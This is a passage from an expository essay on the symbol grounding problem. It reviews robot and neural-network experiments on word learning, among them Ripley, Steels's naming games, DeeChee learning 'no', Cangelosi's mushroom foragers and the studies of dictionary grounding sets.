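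A better defense is that categories compete. Suppose an agent has a prototype for "ball" at a brightness of 0.9 and one for "cup" at 0.6. It will call anything above 0.75 a ball. If a teacher then introduces "shoe", with a prototype at 0.8, the boundary of "ball" moves up to 0.85, and the agent now calls an object at 0.84 a shoe instead of a ball. Its use of "ball" has changed because it learned another word, without seeing any new balls. This looks like the kind of relation between words that Saussure had in mind. The foragers' two signals exclude each other in the same way, so Cangelosi's statement that they have no relations is slightly too strong.

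This exclusion is a by-product of the rule that the agent must choose one label. It holds equally between any two labels, and the agent makes no use of it. Children do seem to use it. Vogt lists the tendency to assume that an object has only one name as an aid to word learning. It allows a child who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside an unfamiliar object to work out that a new word probably refers to the unfamiliar object. An experimenter could give an artificial agent the same problem.

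Vera's learner would have no prototype for the new word and so no basis for a choice. It can already tell that none of its words fits the unfamiliar object, which is one of the abilities it would need. If it also attached the new word to that object for this reason, its knowledge of one word would help it interpret another. An engineer could add that step in one line of code, so passing the test would be weak evidence of a symbol system. Without such a step, the labels remain indices in Deacon's sense.

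### Whether action changes the verdict

The roboticist Deb Roy thinks these labels lack a role in action. In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) argues that a causal link from an object to a word is not enough for grounding, a criticism of both Harnad's 1990 proposal and some of his own earlier systems. If perception produced only an inner picture of a cup, something would have to interpret the picture, and explaining that by a further picture would lead to a regress. Roy ends the regress with prediction. A robot's belief that there is a cup on the table is grounded if the cup caused the belief and the belief supports predictions about what will happen when the robot acts. The robot can check those predictions against its own sensors, without a person to interpret them.

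Roy's example is Ripley, a robot arm with two cameras and touch sensors on its gripper, which works at a table opposite a person. Ripley represents a cup as a *schema*, a network of actions and expected results. If it looks at the cup's location, it should see a cup-shaped region. If it reaches there and closes its gripper, it should feel contact, then get a stable grip, and then be able to move the object. When the expected results don't occur, that is evidence against a cup being there. Ripley grounds "soft" and "hard" similarly, in the resistance its gripper meets as it closes.

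The same scheme can represent the difference between a cup and a photograph of one. For the photograph, Ripley expects looking to succeed and touching to fail. A learner like Vera's has received only photographs, so its use of "slithy" could not distinguish a frog from a picture of one.

Roy also thinks that meaning requires an agent with goals of its own. In *A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning* (2007), Ripley has three drives: to keep its knowledge of the table up to date, to keep its motors cool, and to do as people tell it. The word "heavy" helps Ripley find the object a person wants, but heavy objects also heat its motors and tend to slip. Engineers installed these drives, and they added the drive to stay cool to stop motors from burning out. Even so, a burnt-out motor stops the robot whether or not anybody interprets its words.

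Action strengthens the link between word and object, because the robot can learn from a failed grasp when no teacher is there to correct it. But this does not necessarily make the word a symbol in Deacon's sense. The foragers' signals also guide action, and Cangelosi does not call them symbols. A robot that linked "cup" to a successful grasp as well as to a shape would have two associations instead of one.

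Roy describes a session with Ripley that is harder to explain by association. A person tells Ripley that there is a red cup on its left while Ripley is looking elsewhere. Ripley creates a record of a red cup of unknown size, somewhere on the left side of the table. Asked how big the cup is, it answers that it has no idea. It then looks left, finds the cup and reports that it is small. Ripley had no past or present sensor readings of this cup when it created the record, so it was not running a detector on stored images. It had combined "red", "cup" and "left" into a description, which it later checked by looking.

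This is good evidence of displacement in a listener, but the ability to combine the words comes from grammar rules that Roy's group wrote. The rules determine which word describes what, and whether a sentence reports a fact or makes a request. Without them, Ripley could still check whether something was a cup, but could not have understood the sentence. What the schemas contribute is parts that fit together. Ripley's schema for a cup already contains the actions for lifting it, so "lift the cup" selects something that is there to be selected. (When Roy himself calls a sign "indexical", he means that it conveys where or when something is, which is a different notion from indexical use.)

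Engineers also designed the schemas. Ripley can adjust a schema's color or shape, but it cannot form a new schema for a kind of object its programmers did not provide for. Roy replies that his definition concerns how a robot acquires, checks and maintains its beliefs, not who designed the parts that represent them. This is a fair answer for the belief that a cup is on the left, which Ripley can verify by itself. It is less convincing for the word "cup", because the programmers decided what Ripley should expect of cups in general. Vogt's robots, by contrast, make their own categories for the lamps but do nothing with a lamp except name it.

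Ripley also has trouble representing "There are no cups here." Its schemas stand for things it believes to be present, so it can represent a cup it has not yet seen but has no natural way to represent the absence of cups. Roy suggests adding a list of constraints for the robot to compare with its other beliefs, but leaves that for later work.

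## Learning words through interaction with others

Ripley cannot easily represent "There are no cups here", yet "no" is typically among the first ten words that a child uses. A child can look at a ball when she learns "ball", but she has no such object to look at when she learns "no". She hears "no" from other people, often just as she reaches for something or pushes it away, so she must learn its meaning from what they say and when they say it.

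### What another speaker adds

Adults who talk with a young child are usually trying to get something done rather than teach. In an example Steels gives in *Social Language Learning*, someone says "Give me that pen" and the learner picks up a piece of paper. The speaker says "No, not the paper, the pen" and points. The speaker can correct the action this way without knowing the learner's categories, and the learner also finds out something about the word.

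Steels and Frédéric Kaplan tried this kind of learning with AIBO, Sony's dog-like robot. In a typical session, a person tells the robot to stand up, shows it a red ball and says "look". The robot follows the ball with its camera and glances at the speaker and back. The person then says just "ball", because "this is the ball" would be much harder to process. The robot asks "Ball?" and, when the person says "yes", stores the word with its current view of the ball. Later it names an object by finding the most similar stored view.

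In four sessions, each starting with no words, the robot named three objects correctly 80 to 85 percent of the time, including the mistakes it made while learning. In the session that Steels breaks down by object, it was right about the red ball 92 percent of the time, but about a toy dog only 66 percent. He attributes the difference to a built-in tracker for red objects, which kept the robot looking at the ball while the person named it.

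Kaplan also gave 164 images from these sessions to a program that sorts images into clusters without using any words. It found eight clusters, which reflected lighting and background more than the objects. Even if each cluster were given its best-fitting name, only 47 percent of the images would be named correctly. Steels concludes that a learner cannot find the concepts behind words without the influence of language.

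This conclusion is too strong. The clustering program had neither the words nor the conversation, so the comparison does not show which of the two mattered. A program that received the same images and words but took no part in the conversation would be a better control. The result also depends on the quality of the robot's vision. The vision model behind Vera's learners grouped frogs together before the learners heard any words. The more convincing point is that the conversation produced good data, because it brought the ball into the camera's view when someone said "ball".

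People also respond to a baby's sounds and movements as though they meant something. Nehaniv, Förster and colleagues, in *Interaction and Experience in Enactive Intelligence and Humanoid Robotics*, cite a long-standing hypothesis that babies learn to communicate largely because others treat them as if they already can. This is harder to reproduce with a robot, because the robot has to behave in a way that people want to interpret.

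### How a population settles on a word

A learner also needs to use the same words as everyone else. In the *naming game*, which Steels sets out in *The role of language in learning grounded representations*, agents reach a common vocabulary without anyone in charge. Each agent keeps a list of associations between words and categories, and each association has a score. A round goes as follows:

1. The speaker chooses something to talk about and says the word with the highest score for its category. If it has no word, it may invent one.
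2. The hearer looks up the category with the highest score for that word.
3. The two agents find out whether they meant the same thing, for example by pointing.
4. If they did, both raise the score of the association they used and lower the scores of its competitors. If they did not, both lower the score of the association they used.

Suppose an agent has two words for red, "wabado" with a score of 0.5 and "bolima" with 0.45, and scores change by 0.1. If it says "wabado" and the hearer understands, the scores become 0.6 and 0.35, and the agent will say "wabado" again. If the hearer misunderstands, "wabado" drops to 0.4 and the agent will try "bolima" next time. Agents use a successful word more, so more agents learn it, and it succeeds even more often. In one simulation, the population grew to 1,500 agents while a single word for a given meaning replaced the alternatives.

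These scores distinguish a naming-game agent from the robot in the argument about indices, which relied only on "ball" and balls occurring together. If other agents stop understanding "wabado", the agent drops the word, even though red things look the same. By Santoro and colleagues' criteria, it can take up a convention, help to create one and change it. But it responds to a misunderstanding only by lowering a score, and it has no way to propose a name or object to one. Its words also have no relations to one another beyond competing for the same meaning, so they remain indices in Deacon's sense.

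### Steels's claim to have solved the problem

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) bases the claim in his title on games of this kind. He calls a word grounded if its user has a method, such as a classifier for camera images, for deciding whether an object fits the word's concept. He sets aside words such as "serendipity", for which no perceptual method could exist.

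Robots have had words that are grounded in this sense since at least the early 1970s, when Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid there. But Steels thinks the meanings came from Shakey's programmers, because they had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean in terms of its sensors. Later robots, including Roy's, learned their own methods from examples. Steels does not accept these as a solution either, because people still chose the examples and supplied a ready-made language. The remaining task is to build agents that make their own distinctions, ground them, and agree on words for them.

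His main example is a guessing game about colors that he developed with Tony Belpaeme. Two robots walk up to a table of color samples. The speaker picks a sample and, as in a discrimination game, finds or creates a color category that sets it apart. It then says its word for the category, or makes one up from random syllables. The hearer guesses which sample the speaker meant and points to it. Both robots then adjust the scores of their categories and words.

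A population of 20 agents eventually succeeded in almost every game. Their color categories also became more alike than those of agents that only played discrimination games, which is good evidence that naming can shape categories as well as label them. Steels treats the success rate as an objective test of his claim, because agents that failed to coordinate their meanings would succeed only by chance.

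His reason for rejecting robots with human teachers seems too strict. Children who learn English also get their words from other people, who often choose the examples too. If that prevented a learner from having grounded words, few people would have any. The color game may help explain how a language could begin, but a learner can have grounded words without having helped to invent them.

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2015) asks for whom the games are a success. The programmers decided that pointing to the right sample counts as success and chose the settings that lead to it. Müller also regards the robots as purely formal devices of the kind Searle attacked. They may model what communication does, but "a model of lactation does not produce milk".

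Steels's team did not tell the agents which colors to distinguish or what to call them, but it did supply the turn-taking, the pointing, the scoring rules and the color samples. Steels notes that a table of blue samples leads to fine distinctions among blues. After his talk, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gain by aligning their words. Steels answered that their communication would otherwise fail, so these agents have no purpose for communicating beyond communication itself.

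This is a problem by a standard Steels sets in the same chapter. He describes a meaning as a feature that matters to someone for some purpose, as color matters to a person who wants to avoid poisonous mushrooms. He adds that the grounding problem is solved only if researchers understand how individuals come to choose the meanings they find worthwhile. Cangelosi's foragers come closer to meeting this standard, since a forager that ignores a useful signal may go hungry, while the color robots, like Vogt's, only name what they see.

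Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objects to the choice of game. He considers colors unrepresentative of categories in general. He also thinks that the great advantage of language is that people can learn a new category by being told about it, without trial and error, and that language did not evolve so that agents looking at the same objects could tell each other which one they had in mind. In the color game, the hearer can always see the sample, so no agent learns about something it has not encountered.

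How much these objections matter depends on which problem Steels meant to solve. Müller separates an "easy" problem, how to reproduce the abilities and functions that go with meaning, from a "hard" one, how anything physical comes to mean something, which for him includes the experience of understanding. He counts the language games among the existing answers to the easy problem, which he thinks is the only urgent one of the two. The color game partly succeeds on the easy problem, because it covers naming visible things but leaves out most of what people do with words.

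### How DeeChee learns a word

At the University of Hertfordshire, a child-sized iCub robot named DeeChee learned English from people who knew little or nothing about how it worked. In earlier experiments it had learned the sounds of words, names for objects and their properties, and some two-word utterances. For the work on the word "no", the researchers also gave it a simple form of motivation, a number between −1 and 1.

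The robot sits across a table from its teacher, with five boxes between them, each printed with a shape such as a heart. If the teacher picks up a box that the robot "likes", its motivation rises to 1, and it smiles and holds out its hand. If it "dislikes" the box, its motivation falls to −1, and it frowns and turns its head away. If it is neutral about the box, it only watches.

DeeChee learns between sessions. The researchers transcribe the teacher's speech, and a program picks out one word from each utterance, the one that the teacher stressed most:

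stress = highest pitch × highest energy × duration

The program first puts the three measurements on a common scale. It then stores the stressed word with the robot's state during that utterance, including what the robot was doing, which box it was dealing with, whether it saw a face, and its motivation. In "No, you don't like the moon", the stressed word may be "no" or "moon", and the program stores whichever it is with the robot's frown and turned head.

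In the next session, the robot compares its current state with the stored ones about 30 times a second and uses the three nearest to select a word. Suppose the teacher has just picked up the heart, and this time the robot dislikes it, so its current state is "turning away, heart, −1". The simplified memory below has four entries, and the last column shows how many of the three items in each entry differ from that state.

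| Stored word | Behavior | Box | Motivation | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heart" | reaching | heart | 1 | 2 |
| "moon" | watching | moon | 0 | 3 |
| "no" | turning away | moon | −1 | 1 |
| "no" | turning away | square | −1 | 1 |

The three nearest entries are the two for "no" and the one for "heart", so "no" wins by two to one. Each word has a counter that rises when the word wins and falls when it loses, and the robot says the word only when its counter reaches a threshold. In this case it says "no" about the heart, although its teacher has never done so.

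To avoid repeating itself, the robot then ignores "no" until it says something else or its state changes. That leaves "heart" and "moon". If it picks the nearer entry, it says "heart" next, and the teacher hears "no", "heart". The robot has no rule for combining words. It says the two words that best match its state, one after the other, and they happen to sound like a short sentence in which "no" applies to "heart".

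### The "no" experiment

Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv (2017), in *Robots That Say "No"*, tested this system with ten participants. Each taught DeeChee for five sessions of about five minutes, at least a day apart. Without mentioning negation, the researchers asked them to teach it the names of the shapes, to talk to it as they would to a two-year-old, and to expect it to have likes and dislikes. The robot's likes and dislikes changed between sessions, so participants could not avoid showing it boxes that it disliked. The robot began with an empty memory for each participant and could say only words that this person had used.

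The researchers expected people to produce what developmental psychologists call *intent interpretations*, in which an adult puts a child's apparent feelings or wishes into words, and they did. "No, you don't like that", said to a frowning child, is a negative intent interpretation. About one in six or seven of the participants' utterances contained a negative word, more than four times the rate in an earlier, almost identical experiment in which the robot showed no emotions. Negative intent interpretations made up 31 percent of the negative utterances, questions such as "Don't you like it?" 30 percent, and factual denials such as "No, it's not a heart" 22 percent. People also tended to stress "no", which became the second most common word to enter the robot's memory.

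The method works only if people say "no" at the right time, and they mostly did. When a participant produced a negative intent interpretation, the robot was in a negative state 66 percent of the time and in a positive state 9 percent of the time. When participants asked the questions, the robot was in a neutral state about as often as a negative one, so the timing of the questions was much less helpful.

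Two coders then judged from an observer's point of view whether the robot's negative utterances were apt. The success rate was 66.1 percent. This figure is shaky, because the second coder judged only about a fifth of the utterances and the two often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.41 (0.46 in the researchers' later paper), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is also hard to say whether 66.1 percent is good. A robot that said "no" at random would often be right, since it disliked two of the five boxes in every session, and nobody has measured how often toddlers use "no" aptly.

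Much of the disagreement arose because DeeChee could not hear during the sessions. It learned from recordings afterwards, and the participants did not know this. If someone asked "Is this a heart?" and the robot said "no" two seconds later, it was not answering the question. The coders could not tell whether such a "no" was a denial that the shape was a heart or a refusal to play. Förster and colleagues point out that people expect a reply within about a second, and that a later "no" becomes ambiguous. They conclude that the meaning of "no" depends on its place in the conversation, which a robot that cannot hear can get right only by luck.

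### When people forbid things

In a companion experiment, reported in *Robots Learning to Say "No"*, Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2019) tested another possible origin of the word "no". The psychoanalyst René Spitz had proposed that children learn it mainly from parents who forbid things. In his account, a prohibition frustrates the child, who connects the word with that feeling and later uses it against the parent.

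Ten participants again taught DeeChee over five sessions, but in the first three, some boxes were forbidden. Participants were told to push the robot's arm back if it reached for one, and this pressure turned its motivation negative. The last two sessions were the same as in the first experiment.

The robot did much worse in the experiment with prohibitions than in the first experiment, although prohibitions seemed an ideal source of negative words. Every prohibition contained a negative word, and in 61 percent of them it was the most stressed word. In the last two sessions, the coders judged 33 percent of the robot's negative utterances apt, compared with 74 percent in the same sessions of the first experiment. When the researchers left out participants whose robot had produced fewer than ten negative utterances, the figures were 28 and 64 percent.

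The prohibitions were badly timed. In 46 percent of them, participants did not restrain the robot at all, and in another 12 percent they spoke before they touched it. Only 18 percent came while they were holding its arm back. Often they just moved the box out of reach. Moving the box would probably annoy a toddler, but DeeChee has no goal of getting it, so it kept smiling. Suppose both entries for "no" in the four-entry memory had the robot reaching happily, with a motivation of 1. The next time it reached for a box it liked, such as a triangle, those entries would be among the nearest and it would say "no".

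This does not refute Spitz, since the participants may have been shy of touching a robot, and parents may behave differently. But if children learn "no" from prohibitions that come before the frustration, they cannot do it by storing the word with whatever they feel when they hear it. Förster and colleagues suggest that the learner would need goals and some way to learn which actions other people will block. Alternatively, an angry tone of voice may upset the child directly, so that the word and the feeling still coincide.

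### What the robot's "no" is

DeeChee's "no" can be described most simply as indicating the robot's motivational state. The robot says the word when it is in a state like those in which people said "no" to it before. This use is indexical, like that of "ball", but "no" is connected with something in the speaker rather than something on the table. This is a modest advance over robots that can learn only names for visible things, modest because the robot's "dislike" is a number that the researchers assigned to each box.

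Wittgenstein wrote of *language games* to stress that words get their meaning from the activities people use them in. Nehaniv and colleagues cite his example of a builder who calls out "slab" to get another builder to bring a slab. On this view, someone who knows what to do with the word at that point in the work knows what it means. Likewise, DeeChee refuses a box if it says "no" when offered one and the person offering it takes this as a refusal, even if the word doesn't stand for anything inside the robot.

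Nehaniv and colleagues connect this with the *enactive* approach to the mind, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed in a 1991 book. Enactivists hold that an organism brings about a meaningful world through its activity, instead of building an internal picture of a world that is already there. The robot's head shake, which nobody programmed, illustrates this. The robot turned away from a disliked box, the participant moved the box back into view, and the robot turned away again. Their actions together produced what looked like a head shake.

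A skeptic can use the same example to argue that observers supply the meaning, as they do for a printed word. The robot was avoiding a box, and the participant saw a gesture because people know what head shakes mean. Similarly, the coders classified some of the robot's utterances as factual denials or as agreement with what a participant had said, although the robot had heard nothing. The claim that the robot manages without representations is also doubtful. It stores identifiers for boxes and behaviors that engineers defined, and these are representations in the ordinary sense of computer science.

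The skeptic's reading leaves out that the robot, unlike printed words, changes in response to how people interpret it. When a participant interprets a frown as "No, you don't like it", the interpretation enters the robot's memory and changes what it says the next time it frowns. The participant used "no" to describe the robot, but when the robot says it, the word works as a refusal. The interpretation therefore helps to make itself true, much as the hypothesis about babies predicts.

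But DeeChee never learns from how people respond to its own "no". If one group of people always took the box away when the robot said "no", and another group held it closer, a child in the robot's place would soon use the word differently with each group. DeeChee would do so only to the extent that the groups stressed different words. People can respond to what the robot says, but their responses never count as success or failure for it. This also limits the comparison with Wittgenstein's builders, since a builder who called "slab" and got a bucket would call again.

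The evidence doesn't support the idea that DeeChee's "no" is a symbol of negation. A speaker who uses "no" or "not" as a symbol must be able to apply it to other words, so that "not a heart" excludes hearts but leaves other shapes possible. The robot would also have to understand "no ball" the first time it heard the phrase. DeeChee does not respond to words at all, and its "no" followed by "heart" is just two separate signals in sequence. A toddler's first "no" may not be a symbol of negation either. Children use the word to refuse things before they use it to deny statements, and DeeChee's "no" at best resembles that early refusal.

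### Learning from whether a word worked

Förster and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as a way for a robot to benefit from using words successfully. Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke make a broader case for learning from use in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (2024). They argue that children work out what a speaker is trying to achieve in a shared situation, while language models, trained mostly on text, do not learn this way. They attribute several of the models' weaknesses to this difference, including their need for huge amounts of text and their limited logical reasoning. The criticism of their reasoning quickly became outdated, but children still learn to talk from far fewer words than language models do.

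Beuls and Van Eecke favor an alternative in which artificial agents learn through purposeful exchanges about a scene. For example, a learner might have to answer a question about some colored shapes. After finding out whether its answer was right, it can revise its interpretation of the question. This depends on a task that researchers designed, as the color game does. But unlike DeeChee, the learner has a reason to change how it understands a word when that understanding fails.

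## How words come to stand in relations to other words

DeeChee could say "no" and then "heart", but neither word affected what the other meant. Ripley did combine words, but only by following grammar rules that its programmers had written. Neither robot shows how an agent that has separate names could learn by itself to combine them. Harnad suggested no mechanism for this step. In papers from 1999 and 2001, Cangelosi simulated a population that had to make it. He uses "symbol" in Deacon's sense.

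### Foragers with two-word signals

The foragers live in a grid of 100 by 100 cells with about 1,200 mushrooms of six types, three edible and three poisonous. The types differ in color in the 1999 paper and in size in the 2001 paper, but the foragers perceive only strings of 18 binary digits. Each type has its own three digits that are always 1, and the rest are random. A forager gains a point when it collects an edible mushroom and correctly identifies its type. It loses a point for a poisonous mushroom of any type. It therefore has to distinguish four categories: the three edible types and poisonous mushrooms as a group.

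For the first 300 generations, the 80 foragers did not communicate. The 20 best reproduced, with small random changes to their offspring's networks. Nine of ten populations evolved to collect and identify the mushrooms correctly, while the tenth kept confusing two of the edible types.

From generation 301 on, the 20 parents stay with their 80 offspring, only to talk to them. A parent perceives the nearest mushroom and produces two words, and the child decides what to do. The child perceives the mushroom's digits only 10 percent of the time, so it usually relies on the words. It also practices naming mushrooms from their digits, and the program adjusts its network toward the words its parent used. Random noise in this correction allows the language to change. Children do not inherit what their parents learned, so each generation must learn the words again.

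The words are eight output units of the network, which Cangelosi divided into a group of two and a group of six. Only the most active unit in each group counts, so every signal contains one word from each group. At first the words mean nothing. Cangelosi ran the nine successful populations twice each, with different random starting vocabularies, for another 100 generations:

| | One group does all the work | Pairs without a consistent pattern | Verb–noun pairs | Total |
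|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good languages | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Imperfect languages | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A good language distinguishes all four things that matter to a forager. In a verb–noun language, one word from the group of two is used for every edible type and the other for every poisonous type, while words from the group of six distinguish the types. Cangelosi translates the two "verbs" as "approach" and "avoid". In the populations with good languages, the best foragers eventually scored slightly higher than before communication began (99 points against 91), although they rarely perceived a mushroom's digits. He suggests that a few distinct words are easier for a network to process than 18 digits.

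Cangelosi built the two-word form into the network, but not the verbs. If poisonous mushrooms count as one category, there are eight ways to divide the four categories between two words, including using one word for everything. Only one of the eight separates poisonous mushrooms from all edible ones. If all eight were equally likely, this division would appear in about two of 18 runs, but it appeared in 11. This is probably because the foragers had already evolved to approach some mushrooms and avoid others, so their networks already had a distinction that a word could easily attach to.

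Usefulness explains the pattern less well. Verb–noun pairs were nearly as common among the imperfect languages as among the good ones, and the group of six has enough words to name all four categories without a verb. An observer could also translate the "verbs" as the adjectives "edible" and "poisonous", since the foragers' behavior fits both translations.

### What the extension test shows

Cangelosi then gave the networks a version of the test that Sherman and Austin had passed. For this test he taught them a perfect verb–noun language himself, so the result concerns what the networks can learn and not the languages that had evolved. The training had three steps:

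1. The network learns names for two edible types and two poisonous types.
2. It learns to use "approach" with the two edible types and "avoid" with the two poisonous ones.
3. It learns names for the third edible type and the third poisonous type, without any feedback on verbs.

A population passed if it then produced the correct verb for the new types more than 75 percent of the time. Seven of the ten populations passed, which shows that the networks generalized. If each population had picked a verb for each of the two new types by coin toss, it would have had a one-in-four chance of getting both right, and the probability of seven or more passing would have been less than 1 percent.

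Cangelosi concludes that the seven populations related the new names to the verbs, but a simpler possibility is that the mushrooms alone prompted the verb. A forager evolves to approach the third edible type before it learns any words. If that type already produces much the same activity in the network as the other two, the second step of the training attaches "approach" to it as well, and the new name contributes nothing. A chimpanzee that connects "pour" with liquids could pass the ape version of the test in the same way. An experimenter could check this by testing whether the network produces "approach" for the third type after the second step, before teaching the new names. If it does, the name is not needed to explain the verb. Cangelosi also writes that such simple networks can use non-symbolic strategies, and that some of them appeared to.

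Even a network that did rely on the names would have learned only one regularity, which sorts six names into two classes. Each name has one correct verb, so the verb gives a hearer no information beyond the name. In the four-word robot's commands, by contrast, "give cup" and "push cup" call for different actions with the same cup. The foragers' strings have parts, but the parts do not vary independently, so the strings do not form a symbol system in the computational sense.

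Robots that act on commands allow a stricter test. A researcher can teach a robot "push ball" and "give cup", withhold "push cup", and see whether the robot pushes the cup when it first hears that command. The robot can't tell what to do with the cup from seeing it or from hearing the word "cup", so the shortcut open to the foragers would not help. Success would show that the robot can separate the words and recombine them. Jun Tani's group works on robots of this kind. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024) treats combining words as an ability that a robot can develop while it learns language and action together. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) concerns robots that explore by themselves.

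### Learning a word from other words

Relations between words can let a learner acquire a word without encountering its referent. In Harnad's example, a learner acquires "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested whether a neural network can do this in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000). They call the process *grounding transfer*, because the new word gets its connection with the world from the words that describe it.

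They trained ten small networks, each with inputs for a picture and for words. The training for "zebra" went as follows:

| Stage | What the network receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A picture of a horse | A standard picture of a horse |
| Naming | A picture of a horse | The standard picture and "horse" |
| Description | "Horse", "stripes" and "zebra", with no picture | The same words |
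| Test | A picture of a striped horse | "Zebra" |

The networks learned "stripes", "turtle" and "spots" from pictures. They learned "sportoise", an invented name for a spotted turtle, from a description.

The transfer is possible because pictures and words pass through the same few internal units. After the naming stage, a picture of a horse produces activity in these units that leads to the output "horse". The description stage connects "zebra" to the activity associated with "horse" and "stripes". A picture of a striped horse then produces similar activity, and the network outputs "zebra" even though it has never received that picture before.

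Eight of the ten networks named both new animals correctly at least half the time. None of the ten control networks, which skipped the naming stage, reached that level for both animals. Six of them reached it for the zebra but only one for the sportoise, which suggests that many of them tended to say "zebra" regardless of the animal. A description therefore seems to help only if the words in it are already grounded.

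An earlier experiment with shapes is less convincing. The networks learned to name circles, squares, ellipses and rectangles, then learned from words alone that circles and squares are "symmetric" and the others "asymmetric". They applied the new words correctly to 92 percent of the pictures, but the controls did so for 63 percent. Cangelosi and colleagues found a likely reason in the networks' internal activity. Before the networks learned any names, their patterns for circles and squares were already closer together (a distance of 0.82) than either was to the patterns for ellipses and rectangles (1.12 or more). The networks only had to link "symmetric" to an existing group, as may also have happened with the foragers' verbs.

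"Zebra" is more than an index for the successful networks, because the word had never appeared with a zebra and its connection to the animal depends on other words. But the networks receive "horse", "stripes" and "zebra" all at once, in no order and with nothing corresponding to "is", so they learn that the three go together without processing the description as a sentence. The method has no way to teach a word for a horse without stripes. A stricter test would also include plain horses and striped turtles, which the network should not label as zebras.

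In *The Grounding and Sharing of Symbols*, Cangelosi points out that the same process could give an agent a word for something that does not exist, such as a unicorn. He also reports grounding transfer in simulated robots that combine names for actions.

*The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* (2000) compares learning a category by trial and error ("toil") with learning it from someone else's description ("theft"). When mushroom foragers using the two methods competed, those using theft always won, though someone still has to ground the first words by toil.

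### How much definitions can supply

The dictionary studies by Harnad's group estimate how much toil an entire vocabulary requires. To find the smallest grounding sets, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues began by repeatedly removing every word that no remaining definition used. The words left at the end form the *Kernel*, which can define all the words outside it. The Kernel consists of the Core and small surrounding groups of words called *Satellites*.

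| Dictionary | Words analyzed | Kernel | Core | Satellites | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 232 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 540 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 2,978 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 3,410 | 1,094 |

The Core cannot define the Satellites, so every smallest set needs words from both. Each dictionary has one Kernel but a vast number of smallest sets, so two learners could ground different words directly and reach the same vocabulary.

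In all four dictionaries, more than 70 percent of the words outside the Kernel are one or two steps of definition away from it, and the longest chain, in Merriam-Webster, has 14 steps. But people don't learn words in order of their distance from the Kernel. In a toy dictionary in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), "color" and "eatable" are on the first level, "fruit", "red" and "yellow" on the second, and "apple" and "banana" on the third, though a child is likely to know "apple" long before "eatable".

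It is less clear what kind of words the grounding sets contain. Picard, Lord and colleagues reported in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) that these words are more concrete than the rest of the dictionary and that Satellite words are more abstract. A year later, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found the Satellites more concrete than both the Core and the rest of the dictionary.

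Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to improve on the method with eight dictionaries. The older studies could not identify which sense of a word a definition used. Goulet and colleagues used a program to turn each definition into a graph of concepts with numbered senses, so that "admonish" meaning "warn" and "admonish" meaning "scold" are separate items. As they simplified these graphs, the remaining words became more abstract and were words people learn at a younger age. Simplifying ordinary dictionary graphs in the same way had no obvious effect. However, the new method lost more definitions than the old one and has not yet produced figures for the smallest sets. The 2014 counts are still the best available, but they are weak evidence about which words a robot should learn first.

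The counts also assume that a learner can understand a definition once it knows the words in it. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues define "Schadenfreude" as "glee at another's misfortune". Their graphs ignore word order, so "misfortune at another's glee" would be the same definition. The networks that learned "zebra" also ignore word order in descriptions. Both lines of work show how far a vocabulary can grow from a few grounded words, but neither explains how a learner comes to treat a string of words as a description.

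### The reverse problem

Harnad starts with names and then combines them, whereas Deacon's "ungrounding" problem is how words become detachable from the events they are part of. In *Ungrounding symbols in language development*, Rączaszek-Leonardi and Deacon (2018) argue that the usual way of posing the grounding problem may be part of what makes it so hard, and they draw conclusions for both children and artificial systems.

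Rączaszek-Leonardi, Nomikou and colleagues (2018), in *Language Development From an Ecological Perspective*, explain this account using scenes from videos of mothers and babies. In one, a three-month-old boy turns his head to the side. His mother looks the same way, asks what is there, then picks up a toy cube and shakes it. He may not have wanted the cube, but if his mother responds like this often enough, he can learn to direct her attention by looking at things. The researchers call such regularities "social physics". Caregivers repeat these sequences so reliably that a baby can learn to predict and control them.

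Babies first encounter words as additional parts of sequences of interaction. A mother says "hello" when her drowsy son opens his eyes. In a game of peekaboo soon afterwards, she says it whenever he smiles, each time with the same rise and fall in pitch, and stops when he stops smiling. "Hello" works as an index for the baby because it belongs to a particular moment and helps him predict what comes next, though it does not name anything. Another mother repeats the German word "rolle" for as long as she is rolling her son onto his side. The repeated sound resembles the movement, so the word works partly as an icon. On this account, even a noun such as "ball" is at first a way to steer the baby's attention or actions.

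Utterances need connections with other utterances to become detachable. In one scene, an eight-month-old boy holds a tube of cream while he and his mother take turns making sounds. At first both look at the tube, but then he lowers it and they exchange three more pairs of sounds, his rising slightly in pitch and hers falling. By then they are responding to each other's sounds more than to the tube. In a finger game, a mother "walks" her fingers up her three-month-old daughter's body while she talks about a climbing mouse, knocks on the girl's forehead for the door and touches her nose for "Mrs. Noseman". The parts of the speech match the parts of the action, which could help the girl notice that the speech has parts. Parents also use the child's name in many different sentences, so the child hears a familiar word combined with different words.

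Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues say their account needs evidence that relations between utterances become more prominent in a baby's surroundings with age, and that these relations start to influence what the baby and caregiver do together. On the first point, they report that between three and six months, mothers and babies vocalize at the same time less and less but look at each other at the same time more and more, so speech acquires its own turn-taking pattern. They have much less evidence for the second point. The babies in these scenes are eight months old at most and do not yet combine words, so the researchers turn to the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin, whose trainers had to eliminate wrong combinations step by step. The account is therefore convincing about what words are like before they become detachable, but it only sketches how they become detachable.

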